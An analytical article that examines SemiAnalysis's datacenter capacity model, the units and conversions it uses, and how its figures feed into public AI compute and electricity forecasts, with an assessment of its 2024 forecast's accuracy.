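# The SemiAnalysis datacenter model as a source for AI compute forecasts

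## What the model measures and how it is built

The Datacenter Industry Model is a commercial dataset that estimates, building by building, how much electrical capacity the world's datacenters have for computing equipment, which companies use that capacity, and when more of it will open. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers semiconductors and AI, sells the full dataset to companies and investors and occasionally publishes charts and totals from it in its newsletter. The firm was founded in 2020 and has 78 employees, according to *SemiAnalysis*, a company profile on the jobs site Built In. Many people who aren't customers also read the model's figures, partly because there is no comprehensive public database of datacenter locations, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out. Anyone forecasting how much computing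 AI developers will have in 2028, or how much electricity they will use, has to start from some estimate of the buildings.

According to SemiAnalysis' current product page, *Datacenter Industry Model*, the model covers more than 6,000 facilities and more than 200 companies, with quarterly updates and data from 2017 to 2032. Some facilities belong to hyperscalers, the largest computing operators, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Others are colocation sites, which a developer builds and leases to tenants. For each hyperscaler, the model separates self-built capacity, leased capacity and rented GPU clouds. It also names the end customer for each megawatt, since a building that Microsoft leases may be running OpenAI's models. For OpenAI and Anthropic, SemiAnalysis also offers a split between training and inference (running a finished model for its users) inside individual buildings.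 Permits and satellite images would not reveal that split, so it must rest on other information or on assumptions.

The dataset covered about 3,500 datacenters, all in North America, when *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) set out the approach in March 2024. For Asia-Pacific, China, Latin America and EMEA (Europe, the Middle East and Africa), SemiAnalysis used regional totals from another firm, Structure Research, and added a few projects it tracked by satellite, such as a pipeline of up to 1,000 MW in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. A later SemiAnalysis product description gave a count of over 4,000 datacenters and a series from 2023 to 2030. The count later rose to 5,000 and then to 6,000. Much of that growth presumably reflects wider coverage rather than new construction, so comparing an old total with a new one requires some care. SemiAnalysis is still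 advertising for one analyst to help expand the Asia-Pacific data and another to help build a China model with a location-by-location tracker, which suggests that the data behind a global total are more reliable for Texas than for Guangdong.

### Critical IT power, utilization and PUE

The model's basic unit is critical IT power, which is the electrical capacity available on the datacenter floor to computing, storage and network equipment. It excludes overhead such as cooling, lighting and losses in power delivery. Facility power includes both IT power and this overhead. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power, so a PUE of 1.25 means overhead equal to 25% of IT power, and a building with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0.

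Patel and colleagues put PUE at 1.5 to 1.6 for a typical enterprise colocation site and below 1.4 for most hyperscale sites. They say most AI datacenter designs target a PUE below 1.3, while Google claims under 1.10 for some of its buildings. A site with 100 MW of critical IT power therefore needs about 110 MW in one of Google's best buildings and about 155 MW at the 2022 industry average of 1.55. They also call PUE a very flawed metric because it counts the fans inside a server as IT equipment. By their account, replacing fans with liquid cooling lowers IT power by up to 10% per rack, with no change in the computing done.

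Critical IT power is a capacity, and equipment seldom draws all of it. Power utilization is the average fraction of that capacity the equipment draws. The AI literature also uses "utilization" for how efficiently a chip does its arithmetic, which is a different measure.

Patel and colleagues work through an example with 20,480 Nvidia H100s, then the standard AI accelerator (a chip built for AI work). An H100 has a thermal design power of 700 W. Its share of the server's other components, such as processors, memory and network cards, adds about 575 W, for a total of 1,275 W. Storage servers, management servers and network switches for the whole cluster raise the total to 1,389 W per GPU, nearly double the chip's own rating. The remaining figures follow by multiplication. The last row of the table is not in the article but follows from the same inputs, and all results are calculated from unrounded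 values.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Critical IT power | 20,480 GPUs × 1,389 W | 28.4 MW |
| Average IT consumption | critical IT power × 80% utilization | 22.8 MW |
| Average draw from the grid | average IT consumption × PUE of 1.25 | 28.4 MW |
| Facility power | critical IT power × PUE of 1.25 | 35.6 MW |

The average draw comes to 249,185 MWh over a year, which would cost $20.7 million at the average US tariff of 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

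The first and third rows have the same value only because 0.8 × 1.25 equals 1. The first is the capacity an operator must build or lease before it can plug in the chips, and it covers IT equipment alone. The third is the average power the whole site, including cooling, draws from the grid. At 90% utilization, the grid draw would rise to 32 MW. At 80% utilization with a PUE of 1.10, it would fall to 25 MW. The critical IT power would stay at 28.4 MW in both cases. The utility has to plan for something closer to the 35.6 MW in the last row, since all the chips may run at full power at once.

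The same article comes close to treating the coincidence as a conversion rule when it equates an International Energy Agency forecast of 90 TWh for AI datacenters in 2026 with about 10 GW of critical IT power. Spread over the 8,760 hours of a year, 90 TWh is an average draw of 10.3 GW, which matches 10 GW of critical IT power only if utilization times PUE is about one.

The 1,389 W figure also involves an apparent inconsistency. Patel and colleagues describe the server's 10,200 W as its expected average power in normal operation, but then take 80% of a total built on that number because, they say, equipment does not run at its full design capability. If 10,200 W were an average, the 80% would correct for this twice. It is more likely close to a maximum, since GPUs at their full rated power account for more than half of it. In that case, the critical IT figure is still correct, and only the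 description of 10,200 W as an average is wrong.

### The supply side, from land to live load

SemiAnalysis places each facility at one of five stages, and the evidence changes from stage to stage.

At the land and permits stage there is nothing to photograph, so analysts look for zoning changes, filings in county records and buyers assembling parcels of land. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes software agents that monitor thousands of municipal, county, state and utility websites, some of which still publish scanned PDFs and handwritten exhibits.

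Once a developer breaks ground, SemiAnalysis follows construction through satellite images. Software compares successive images of a site and flags grading, foundations and steel. When commercial satellites don't photograph a site often enough by default, the firm orders images for particular days. Analysts sometimes visit sites in person.

A megawatt figure can first come from measurement at the shell and fit-out stage. SemiAnalysis estimates a building's design capacity from its roofline, its generator yard and the size of its cooling plant. Cooling is a useful proxy because nearly all the electricity that goes into the chips comes out as heat, and the equipment that removes it generally stands on the roof or along the walls. Epoch AI, a research institute that maps large AI datacenters, uses the same proxy. TechSpot describes how Epoch's team identifies the type of cooling and counts the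 units and, where possible, the fans on each. Knuhtsen and colleagues applied this method to a New Jersey site, treating it as half complete while the roof of the 50 MW building held only enough chillers for 25 MW. The Federation of American Scientists notes, however, that the small fans on air-cooled chillers can generally be distinguished only in imagery sharper than 30 centimeters per pixel, and that water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, out of satellites' view.

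A site counts as energized when it has power to draw on. The evidence for this includes substations and transformers, queues of projects awaiting a grid connection, utility filings, and power data that the firm obtains through freedom-of-information requests. Power increasingly comes from turbines on or near the site, which are also visible. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) tracks the growth of a gas plant in Southaven that serves SpaceX's AI datacenters, from 27 turbines (about 495 MW) in February 2026 to 69 turbines (more than 1.2 GW) in July, or roughly 18 MW per turbine. These figures are for generation, which has to cover cooling and losses as well as chips, so they are not equivalent to critical IT power.

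The last stage is live IT load, when the chips are installed and running. Optical satellite imagery cannot show hardware inside a building, so SemiAnalysis matches the site against estimates of accelerator shipments to infer whether its finished, powered building has become a working cluster.

To forecast when capacity will open, the firm also needs to know how long each remaining stage will take. Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros, who leads the model, explained the procedure in a January 2026 interview, which TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026) summarizes. The firm takes the date construction started and adds the time that operator usually needs to build, which gives an expected opening date up to about six quarters ahead. It supplements this estimate with permit filings and leasing commitments from colocation developers. The SpaceX article also lists contracts with neoclouds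 (newer companies that rent out GPUs) and large binding power agreements among the signals the model tracks each quarter.

This procedure depends heavily on the build time. According to the Digest, Meta's old H-shaped datacenters took two to two and a half years to build, a later rectangular design took twelve to fifteen months, and Meta aims to finish its current tent-like structures in six. A Meta site that broke ground in January 2026 could therefore open anywhere between mid-2026 and mid-2028, so the forecaster has to recognize which design is being built. Operators also change how they build, and a method based on past build times is presumably least accurate when they do.

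### Projects that may never exist

Sites where construction has not started are harder to assess, and a model that took announcements at face value would greatly overestimate future capacity. Knuhtsen and colleagues put US requests for large grid connections at more than a terawatt in June 2026 and consider the vast majority highly speculative. In Texas alone, the grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing over 410 GW of requests in April, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss 311 GW of datacenter demand in the state as phantom.

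Their rule of thumb is that a project starts to leave the high-risk phase once it has at least two, and preferably three, of the following:

- secured land, which can mean a completed purchase, a signed purchase agreement, a long ground lease, an exclusivity agreement or control through a shell company;
- a defined power solution, either a grid connection or on-site generation that the developer has procured;
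- approved permits for construction and, where the site will generate its own power, for air emissions.

Orders for equipment with long lead times also count, since they require deposits. The rule is sensible because each item on the list takes money or someone else's consent, while announcing a gigawatt costs almost nothing. But the rule identifies when risk begins to fall, and the article does not state by how much. A project with land and permits but no power passes the two-item version, even though power is often what runs out.

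The model places projects that fall short in 2028 or later, whatever opening date the developer has announced. This is reasonable given the firm's observation that it can take more than four years to get from land purchase to delivery. How the model treats these projects after 2028 is less clear. According to one passage in the article, speculative projects appear in the model from 2028 onward; according to another, the firm leaves low-probability datacenters out of its timelines entirely. Perhaps there is a cutoff, and the firm excludes only the least likely sites. The article also describes the early-stage part of the pipeline as deliberately "structurally oversupplied" in the model. If that means the later years contain more capacity than the firm expects anyone to build, then the total for 2026 is a forecast of specific buildings, while the total for 2030 is partly an inventory of proposals.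 The public descriptions don't make clear whether this is the case.

### The demand side and the reconciliation

The other half of the model starts from chips. A separate SemiAnalysis product, the *Accelerator & HBM Model*, estimates shipments for more than 85 products from 22 vendors and assigns them to more than 60 buyers. HBM is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. SemiAnalysis counts each product in two ways. The first estimates how many chips the industry could make, based on how many wafers the foundries are starting, how much advanced packaging capacity chip companies have booked, and how much memory the memory makers plan to produce. The second tracks actual shipments, independently of that estimate. The firm then reconciles the two counts to estimate shipments, install base (chips already deployed and running) and total computing performance.

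To get from chips to power, SemiAnalysis multiplies the number of each chip by its all-in power, the equivalent of the 1,389 W for an H100. In 2024 Patel and colleagues took Wall Street's consensus of more than three million Nvidia GPUs for the year and got over 4,200 MW of datacenter capacity, just for one vendor's shipments in one year. (They thought the consensus was wrong, but the arithmetic is the same for any count.)

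The model then compares chip deliveries with datacenter capacity. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a cloud company is due to receive chips that need 1,000 MW next year, but only 700 MW of suitable capacity will open. Datacenters are the constraint, and the company must lease more space, delay deliveries or leave chips uninstalled. If 1,300 MW will open instead, chips are the constraint and some halls will stand empty for a while. SemiAnalysis runs this comparison by operator and by region to find whether power, datacenters, memory, logic chips or advanced packaging will run short first. It also compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta will need with what they have under contract. For the United States, SemiAnalysis' *Energy Model* converts the resulting IT capacity into load on each utility, adjusting for PUE and grid reserve margins.

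The best feature of the design is that it estimates the same quantity in two separate ways. An error in the satellite work should show up as more datacenter capacity than the available chips can fill, or more chips than the datacenters can hold. How well this check works depends on how independent the two estimates are, and they are not fully independent. SemiAnalysis makes both, and it uses shipments to judge whether a finished site is live. Once the two estimates have been reconciled, their agreement no longer separately confirms either one. The check is also weaker for later years. The accelerator forecasts stop in 2030, two years before the datacenter series does, and the last years of any chip forecast cover products that nobody has manufactured yet.

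### What SemiAnalysis does not disclose

SemiAnalysis is fairly open about the kinds of evidence it uses but says much less about how it turns that evidence into a number. Knuhtsen and colleagues write, "The full stack is not disclosed publicly." Buyers get the workbook and a call in which analysts explain the methods. Outsiders have the definitions, the five stages, the early-stage rule and the 2024 worked example. They lack site-level values, except for the handful of buildings that appear in articles, so they cannot add up the sites behind a published total or check whether it includes a particular campus.

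The public material also omits the construction-time assumptions and any probability weights. Meta's three designs show how much construction-time assumptions can shift a date. A model can handle a doubtful 1,000 MW site by leaving it out, counting all of it in a later year, or counting 300 MW to reflect a 30% chance, and these choices produce very different totals for 2030. The public material suggests that the model mixes the first two but doesn't give the threshold.

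Epoch AI does similar work to SemiAnalysis on a smaller set of sites. Its public *Methodology* describes how it finds sites, gathers evidence from imagery, permits and company disclosures, and uses models to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost. A reader who disagrees with one of Epoch AI's numbers can therefore identify which step they dispute.

SemiAnalysis also publishes no error ranges with its descriptions of the model and no accuracy figures for the software that analyzes its satellite images. That software has become more important over time. Early product pages described an image-recognition network still in training. By June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues were citing a "Vision Model", trained on hundreds of thousands of images, as grounds for rejecting another firm's estimate of US capacity under construction. They may well be right to reject it, but a reader can't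 tell how much weight to give the software's results without knowing how often it mistakes a warehouse for a datacenter or how far off its megawatt estimates tend to be.

When SemiAnalysis's *Datacenter Industry Model* covered 5,000 facilities, its product page advertised a quarterly comparison of promised and delivered megawatts for every hyperscaler and neocloud. The current page no longer lists that comparison and offers notes on where the firm's dates differ from an operator's. Neither version of the page offers a similar comparison for SemiAnalysis's own past forecasts.

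## How its figures enter public forecasts

Forecasters without paid access to the model use what SemiAnalysis has made public, usually a chart or a total from an article. Epoch AI used such a chart in its August 2024 report, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, and explained its steps in enough detail for a reader to repeat them.

Epoch asked whether the computing used to train the largest AI models could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It looked at power, chip manufacturing, training data and communication delays within training runs, and concluded that power would probably be the first constraint. A training run that stayed on trend would need about 6 GW in 2030, while Epoch expected a single campus to supply 1 to 5 GW. Epoch therefore also estimated how much power one company could get by spreading a run across many US datacenters.

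### From a chart to an 8 GW training run

Epoch derived its starting figure for US datacenter capacity from sources other than SemiAnalysis. Estimates from the International Energy Agency, McKinsey and Goldman Sachs suggested that US datacenters drew a little over 20 GW on average, and Epoch had evidence that they typically use 40% to 60% of their rated capacity. Dividing the average draw by those percentages gives 33 to 50 GW. Epoch settled on 40 GW, then checked this figure against SemiAnalysis.

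The SemiAnalysis chart put North American capacity at the end of 2023 at 22,109 MW for non-AI datacenters and 2,537 MW for AI datacenters. Both figures are critical IT power. Epoch's estimate of the power each chip needs included cooling and other overhead, so it converted the chart's values to facility power with a PUE of 1.5 for non-AI sites and 1.2 for AI sites:

22,109 MW × 1.5 + 2,537 MW × 1.2 ≈ 36,200 MW

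About 3 GW of this total is AI capacity. The conversion is sound, but in the main text Epoch calls the 36 GW "total data center IT capacity in North America", when the IT capacity is 24.6 GW. Only that label is wrong. Epoch correctly tells readers to multiply by PUE in the chart caption and gives the two ratios in a note.

The wrong label can still mislead anyone who copies the sentence without the note. Patel and colleagues put worldwide critical IT power at 49 GW in 2023. North America's share of that total is half at 24.6 GW, but would be almost three quarters at 36 GW. A reader who knows that IT capacity excludes overhead might instead multiply by PUE a second time and get 53 GW.

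Epoch credits the chart to SemiAnalysis's Datacenter Industry Model but doesn't say whether it used a published chart or the paid workbook. It quotes values to the megawatt, so either the chart had labels or Epoch had the underlying numbers. Epoch kept the dates unchanged but used North American AI capacity as a stand-in for US capacity, reasoning that the vast majority is in the United States.

From there, Epoch's calculation had four steps:

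1. Total US capacity grows 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW in 2030.
2. Non-AI capacity grows 8% a year, from 37 GW to about 60 GW.
3. The remaining 30 GW is available for AI, ten times the 3 GW at the end of 2023.
4. The company with the most AI capacity holds 33% of it and devotes 80% of its share to one training run. That is 26% of the 30 GW, or about 8 GW.

SemiAnalysis matters more in the second step than in the cross-check, because Epoch would have started from 40 GW even without the 36 GW total. The second step's 8% growth rate is a SemiAnalysis forecast for non-AI IT capacity from the end of 2023 to the end of 2028, which Epoch discloses only in a note. The same note also gives higher rates. Goldman Sachs expected non-AI energy use to grow 10.7% a year, and SemiAnalysis's own data showed non-AI capacity growing 11% to 13% a year recently. The table repeats Epoch's calculation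 with each rate, with everything else unchanged.

| Non-AI growth per year | Origin of the rate | Non-AI capacity in 2030 | Left for AI | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | SemiAnalysis forecast to 2028 | 59 GW | 31 GW | 8.1 GW |
| 10.7% | Goldman Sachs forecast to 2030 | 68 GW | 22 GW | 5.7 GW |
| 11% | Low end of recent growth | 69 GW | 21 GW | 5.4 GW |
| 13% | High end of recent growth | 77 GW | 13 GW | 3.4 GW |

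Three extra percentage points of non-AI growth shrink the largest training run by a third. The effect is large because AI capacity is calculated by subtracting non-AI capacity from total capacity, so a modest error in either becomes a large error in the difference. The result is just as sensitive to growth in total capacity, and Epoch considered 10% to 30% a year achievable. With non-AI growth back at 8%, the largest run would be about 3 GW if total capacity grew 10% a year and about 16 GW if it grew 20%, roughly the rate in SemiAnalysis's data for 2019 to 2023.

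An 8 GW supply would cover the 6 GW that Epoch thought an on-trend run would need, while 5.4 GW would fall slightly short. That shortfall wouldn't overturn Epoch's conclusion, since Epoch estimated that a 5 GW campus could manage a run of the same size by training for more than 300 days. Epoch also had a reasonable case for using 8%, which was a forecast for most of the period in question, while 11% to 13% were past figures. The 8 GW is best read as the middle of a very wide range, 2 to 45 GW, which Epoch meant as an 80% confidence interval and which contains every result above.

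### AI 2027 and a forecast built on it

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. A supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimated that the world's AI datacenters would need 29 GW in 2026 and 62 GW in 2027.

Dean starts from chips rather than buildings. He projects how many AI chips manufacturers can produce, converts the accumulated stock to H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing performance), and multiplies by the power each one needs. For 2026 he has 40 million H100-equivalents at 700 W each, which gives 28 GW. For 2027 he has 100 million at 550 W, which gives 55 GW rather than his 62 GW. Rounding easily explains the difference from his 2026 figure, but probably not all of the 7 GW difference in 2027.

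Dean's text and notes never name SemiAnalysis. They credit Omdia, another market research firm, for spending on AI servers, and Epoch for efficiency trends and estimates of who owned which chips. Dean cites some other inputs only through links with labels such as "this source", so some of the chip counts could still come from SemiAnalysis. The power figures probably don't, since Dean allows 1,000 W of peak datacenter power for an H100, well below the 1,389 W of IT power in SemiAnalysis's worked example and the 1,700 W, including overhead, that Epoch used.

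Dean cites Epoch's 2024 report, but only its appendix on chip ownership, which uses Omdia and TechInsights data, and not the passage that uses the SemiAnalysis chart. The citation therefore doesn't link his work indirectly to SemiAnalysis. He also misstates one of Epoch's estimates. He says Epoch estimated that Google and Amazon each had 400,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2024, but Epoch gave that range for Google alone and said only that Amazon was unlikely to have more than Google.

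Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, draws heavily on the AI Futures Project's work. Its forecasters cite the project as having estimated 435 GW of AI capacity worldwide by 2030, although Dean's table ends in 2027. They then lower the path to about 370 GW by 2031 because they expect a shortage of the lithography machines that print advanced chips to slow growth. The 370 GW figure is therefore an adjusted version of someone else's extrapolation from chip production.

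To check whether 370 GW is physically possible, the forecasters build on an estimate by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not on the firm's datacenter model. They describe him as a chip researcher and don't mention his affiliation. They assume about 700 lithography machines by 2031, enough in theory to make 780 to 870 GW worth of AI chips from 2026 onward. If half of that capacity goes to AI, the ceiling is 390 to 430 GW, which is above the forecast. This result depends on the 50% share, which is their assumption. At 40%, the ceiling would be 312 to 348 GW, while the forecast requires roughly 340 GW of new capacity in addition to the 30 GW that existed at the start of 2026.

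Europe 2031 also shows how much the choice of unit can matter. It puts China's share of global AI compute at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. It explains this in a note but uses gigawatts because its readers have to plan grids. That is a sensible choice for energy policy, but quoting the 11.5% figure as a measure of computing power would overstate China's share by more than a factor of two.

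### Electricity forecasts and the press

The clearest use of a SemiAnalysis total in policy work is by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. In October 2024, IFP compared five estimates of growth in AI's global power demand to help argue that US electricity generation was expanding too slowly. Two of the five are based on SemiAnalysis's forecast. IFP's description of the underlying work matches the March 2024 article by Patel and colleagues, whose first half was free. The free text gives totals only up to 2026, so IFP presumably took its 2028 value from a chart or from the paid half.

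SemiAnalysis was reporting critical IT power, so IFP multiplied its figure by a PUE of 1.3 and got growth of 90 GW between 2024 and 2028. This implies that the SemiAnalysis figure was about 69 GW of IT power. For its other SemiAnalysis-based estimate, IFP assumed that PUE would fall gradually toward 1.05 by 2030 and got 78 GW.

IFP handled the conversion correctly but then compared average consumption with capacity. Its highest estimate, 130 GW, comes from its own forecast of chip production. For that forecast, IFP multiplied 1,275 W per GPU, based on the maximum draw of an Nvidia server, by 80% utilization and then added overhead. The 130 GW is therefore average consumption, while SemiAnalysis's 90 GW is capacity. Applying the same 80% to the SemiAnalysis figure would reduce it to 72 GW.

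The estimates also cover different periods. IFP presents all five as estimates of demand up to 2030, but its appendix shows that the SemiAnalysis pair stops in 2028. The earlier end date makes SemiAnalysis's forecast look low beside the others, which partly offsets the upward distortion from comparing capacity with average consumption. Even so, the ranking of the five numbers is not very informative.

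In their March 2024 article, Patel and colleagues forecast that worldwide critical IT power would reach 96 GW by 2026, with AI accounting for about 40 GW. They add that this is "purely from chip demand" and that the outlook for physical datacenters is different. The 96 GW is the power the expected chips would need if all of them were installed, so a forecaster who cites it as the capacity that will exist overlooks a possible shortage of datacenters. The article also exists online in two versions with the same forecast. One describes an analysis of over 3,500 North American datacenters and the other of over 1,100, so a citation that gives only the title leaves the sample size uncertain.

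Other prominent electricity forecasts are less connected to SemiAnalysis than their subject suggests. RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) forecasts that AI datacenters will need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. According to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch, RAND took its growth rate of 70% a year from Epoch's 2024 report. RAND's figures are consistent with this, since growing from 68 to 327 GW in three years requires about 69% a year. But the 70% comes from Epoch's analysis of chip manufacturing, which does not use the SemiAnalysis chart.

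EPRI also reuses Epoch's forecast that total US datacenter capacity could grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. It reasonably omits the SemiAnalysis cross-check, since the 40 GW didn't depend on it. But EPRI describes some of the numbers differently. It presents 15% annual growth, Epoch's central estimate, as an aggressive scenario. Its table also shows chip production growing by "up to 70%" a year, although the footnote gives a range of 30% to 100%, with 70% as the medium case. Epoch helped write the paper, so distance from the source can't fully explain these changes.

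EPRI's paper mislabels facility power as "IT demand", as Epoch's report does. It divides 15% of the world's average datacenter consumption, about 7 GW, by 70% utilization to get 10 GW, but the consumption figure already includes cooling. The paper also first gives current AI demand as 10 GW for the world and 5 GW for the United States, but later gives 10 GW for the US AI industry.

EPRI links to SemiAnalysis, including to an article on the specifications of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That link accompanies a calculation in which each chip draws close to 2,000 W. If the wattage comes from the article, EPRI used SemiAnalysis for hardware data, not for anything in the datacenter model.

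Journalists can also pass on the firm's judgment without any figure. *Inside the AI power wars*, a podcast episode from the energy trade publication Latitude Media, features SemiAnalysis's Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros. According to its description, the episode includes a "hyperscaler leaderboard" on which Google remains the most sophisticated about energy. Such a ranking has no units to misreport, but a listener would need to know what Eliahou Ontiveros counts as sophistication before comparing it with anyone else's view.

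### Forecasts that share a source

Similar numbers from two organizations should make readers more confident in both only to the extent that the organizations could have been wrong independently. If both forecasts start from the same SemiAnalysis total and it is 20% too high, both will be too high and still agree.

A second forecast adds little if it relies on the same SemiAnalysis total as the first. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that total has a typical error (standard deviation) of 20%, and each forecaster who uses it adds an independent error of 10%. A single forecast then has a typical error of √(20² + 10²), or about 22%. Averaging two such forecasts reduces this only to about 21%, and averaging a hundred still leaves about 20%, because averaging doesn't reduce the error they share. If the two forecasts had fully independent errors of 22%, their average would have an error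 of about 16%.

IFP's five estimates amount to three separate forecasts. Its two SemiAnalysis-based figures, 90 and 78 GW, are one forecast with two assumptions about cooling efficiency, and the same is true of the two figures it derived from chip production. The third forecast is from Goldman Sachs. The SemiAnalysis-based and chip-based forecasts also overlap somewhat. IFP took the 80% utilization in its chip-based estimate from the same SemiAnalysis article, and both IFP and SemiAnalysis were projecting accelerator shipments, so a slump in chip production would make both forecasts wrong.

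EPRI's paper has a similar problem that doesn't involve SemiAnalysis. The paper reports that several approaches to forecasting AI power demand give broadly similar results, but its main approaches start from the same 10 GW of global AI capacity and assign half of the total to the United States. Their agreement is evidence about growth rates, but not about whether 10 GW or the 50% share was right.

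Epoch's 2024 cross-check is more reliable. Epoch derived its range of 33 to 50 GW from electricity consumption, while SemiAnalysis counted buildings, so the two estimates could easily have disagreed. How closely they match depends on Epoch's choice of PUE. Patel and colleagues put most hyperscale sites below 1.4, and using 1.4 for all non-AI capacity would lower the SemiAnalysis total from 36 to 34 GW, which is still within the range but close to the bottom. Later evidence also supports Epoch's starting point. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, estimates that US datacenters used 192 TWh in 2024, an average of 22 GW. But this supports only the total. Epoch took both its 3 GW for AI and its 8% growth rate for everything else from SemiAnalysis, and the consumption data couldn't test either figure.

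Epoch AI's current work still depends slightly on SemiAnalysis. For its public database of AI datacenters, Epoch estimates a site's IT power and multiplies it by a peak PUE to get facility power. The default PUE for operators other than hyperscalers is 1.4, and in support of it Epoch cites SemiAnalysis's value of 1.35 for a typical colocation site and an industry survey average of 1.44. This doesn't affect comparisons of Epoch's and SemiAnalysis's IT power estimates, because Epoch applies the PUE afterward. If their facility power estimates agree, a little of that agreement would come from the shared assumption, though using 1.35 instead of 1.4 changes a site's total by less than 4%.

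A forecast that avoids SemiAnalysis may still share sources with other forecasts. Smith and colleagues got their input data from Omdia, S&P Global and the International Data Corporation. Epoch's chip ownership estimates and Dean's forecast also used Omdia's data, so an Omdia error could affect all three. Revisions can also leave a forecast out of date. Smith and colleagues slightly lowered their estimates of past US electricity use, mainly because the reported GPU shipments for 2023 and 2024 had come down and they had revised their assumptions about AI servers' power draw. They could rerun their model with the new data, but a forecaster who had copied a total from their 2024 report would have to notice the change and replace the number by hand.

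## How accurate the forecasts have been

Outsiders can test only the SemiAnalysis forecasts that appeared in free articles. The March 2024 forecast is the most useful of these because it gives specific numbers and its target date has nearly passed.

### The March 2024 forecast

Patel and colleagues forecast that critical IT power worldwide would reach 96 GW by 2026, including about 40 GW for AI. They expected AI to pass 10 GW by early 2025. They also attributed 90% of the growth from 2023's 49 GW to AI, which would be 42 GW, slightly more than their total for AI. They evidently rounded these figures, so a miss of two or three gigawatts would mean little.

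SemiAnalysis offered the forecast partly as a correction to the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose *Electricity 2024* report put AI datacenters at 90 TWh in 2026. SemiAnalysis calculated that this would power 7.3 million H100s. It estimated that Nvidia alone would have shipped chips with the power needs of more than 5 million H100s by the end of 2024, so the IEA's figure left little room for two more years of sales.

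The IEA had also started from hardware. According to the extract in *Data Centres and Energy* (2024), it calculated that the 100,000 units Nvidia shipped in 2023 would use 7.3 TWh a year. That is about 8.3 kW each, so the units must be servers rather than chips. The IEA then expected the AI industry's consumption to grow at least tenfold by 2026. Patel and colleagues leave out the "at least", but they were right that the figure was too low.

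The IEA's later estimates confirm this. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* (2026) reports the IEA's estimate that AI-focused datacenters used 155 TWh in 2025, already 72% above the old forecast for 2026. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts growth during 2025 at 50%. This implies that they used about 103 TWh in 2024, an average draw of 11.8 GW. With the 80% utilization and PUE of 1.25 from SemiAnalysis's worked example, critical IT power would also be 11.8 GW. The prediction that AI would pass 10 GW by early 2025 therefore holds too, although the IEA's "AI-focused" category may not match SemiAnalysis's definition.

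The 40 GW forecast for 2026 is harder to check because the independent estimates use different units and measure different things. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips sold by the major manufacturers by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW of facility power. It also puts the combined IT power of 99 known datacenters at 15.7 GW. The table converts each estimate to critical IT power.

| Source and date | What the estimate covers | Published figure | Critical IT power |
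|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, forecast for 2026 | Demand from expected chip shipments | about 40 GW | about 40 GW |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips sold, whether or not installed | 30 GW facility power | 21–25 GW |
| IEA, average for 2025 | Electricity used by AI-focused datacenters | 155 TWh | 17–23 GW |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Capacity at 99 tracked sites | 15.7 GW | 15.7 GW |

The range for chips sold assumes a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. The IEA range assumes a PUE of 1.3, which is the ratio across Epoch's 99 sites. It also assumes that average consumption is 60% to 80% of capacity, which Epoch considers typical.

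SemiAnalysis was forecasting demand from chips, so chips sold are the fairest comparison. If the 21 to 25 GW at the end of 2025 grew by 50% in 2026, it would reach 32 to 38 GW. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes datacenter power needs as doubling every year, and at that rate the total would reach 43 to 50 GW. The forecast of 40 GW falls between these two ranges, which is a good result for a prediction made almost three years ahead. The comparison mostly tests chip numbers, because Epoch and SemiAnalysis convert chips to power at nearly the same rate. Epoch multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to get facility power, and the multiplier in SemiAnalysis's H100 example is 2.48.

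The forecast describes operating capacity less accurately. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* points out that delivered chips can take more time to install and bring online. Under SemiAnalysis's assumptions, 40 GW of critical IT power running for a whole year would use 350 TWh. AI-focused consumption would have to more than double in 2026 to reach that, and the IEA expects it to reach only 465 TWh in 2030. Some analysts consider the IEA too conservative, but reading the 40 GW as equipment running throughout 2026 probably overestimates the year's electricity use by a wide margin.

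Epoch's 15.7 GW is better read as a lower bound than as a competing estimate of the total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database covered about 44% of global AI compute in September, across 86 sites. Dividing 15.7 GW by 44% gives 36 GW, but Epoch presumably calculated the 44% from chip sales, so the result may just reproduce the shipment estimate.

The 96 GW total is nearly untestable. It implies 56 GW for everything except AI, and the IEA's figure of 330 TWh for non-AI datacenters in 2025 is consistent with anything from 42 to 63 GW of critical IT power, depending on whether they use 60% or 40% of their capacity (at a PUE of 1.5). Estimates of total consumption in 2025 also differ. S&P Global's is about 60% higher than the IEA's, and Our World in Data attributes almost two-thirds of the gap to cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out.

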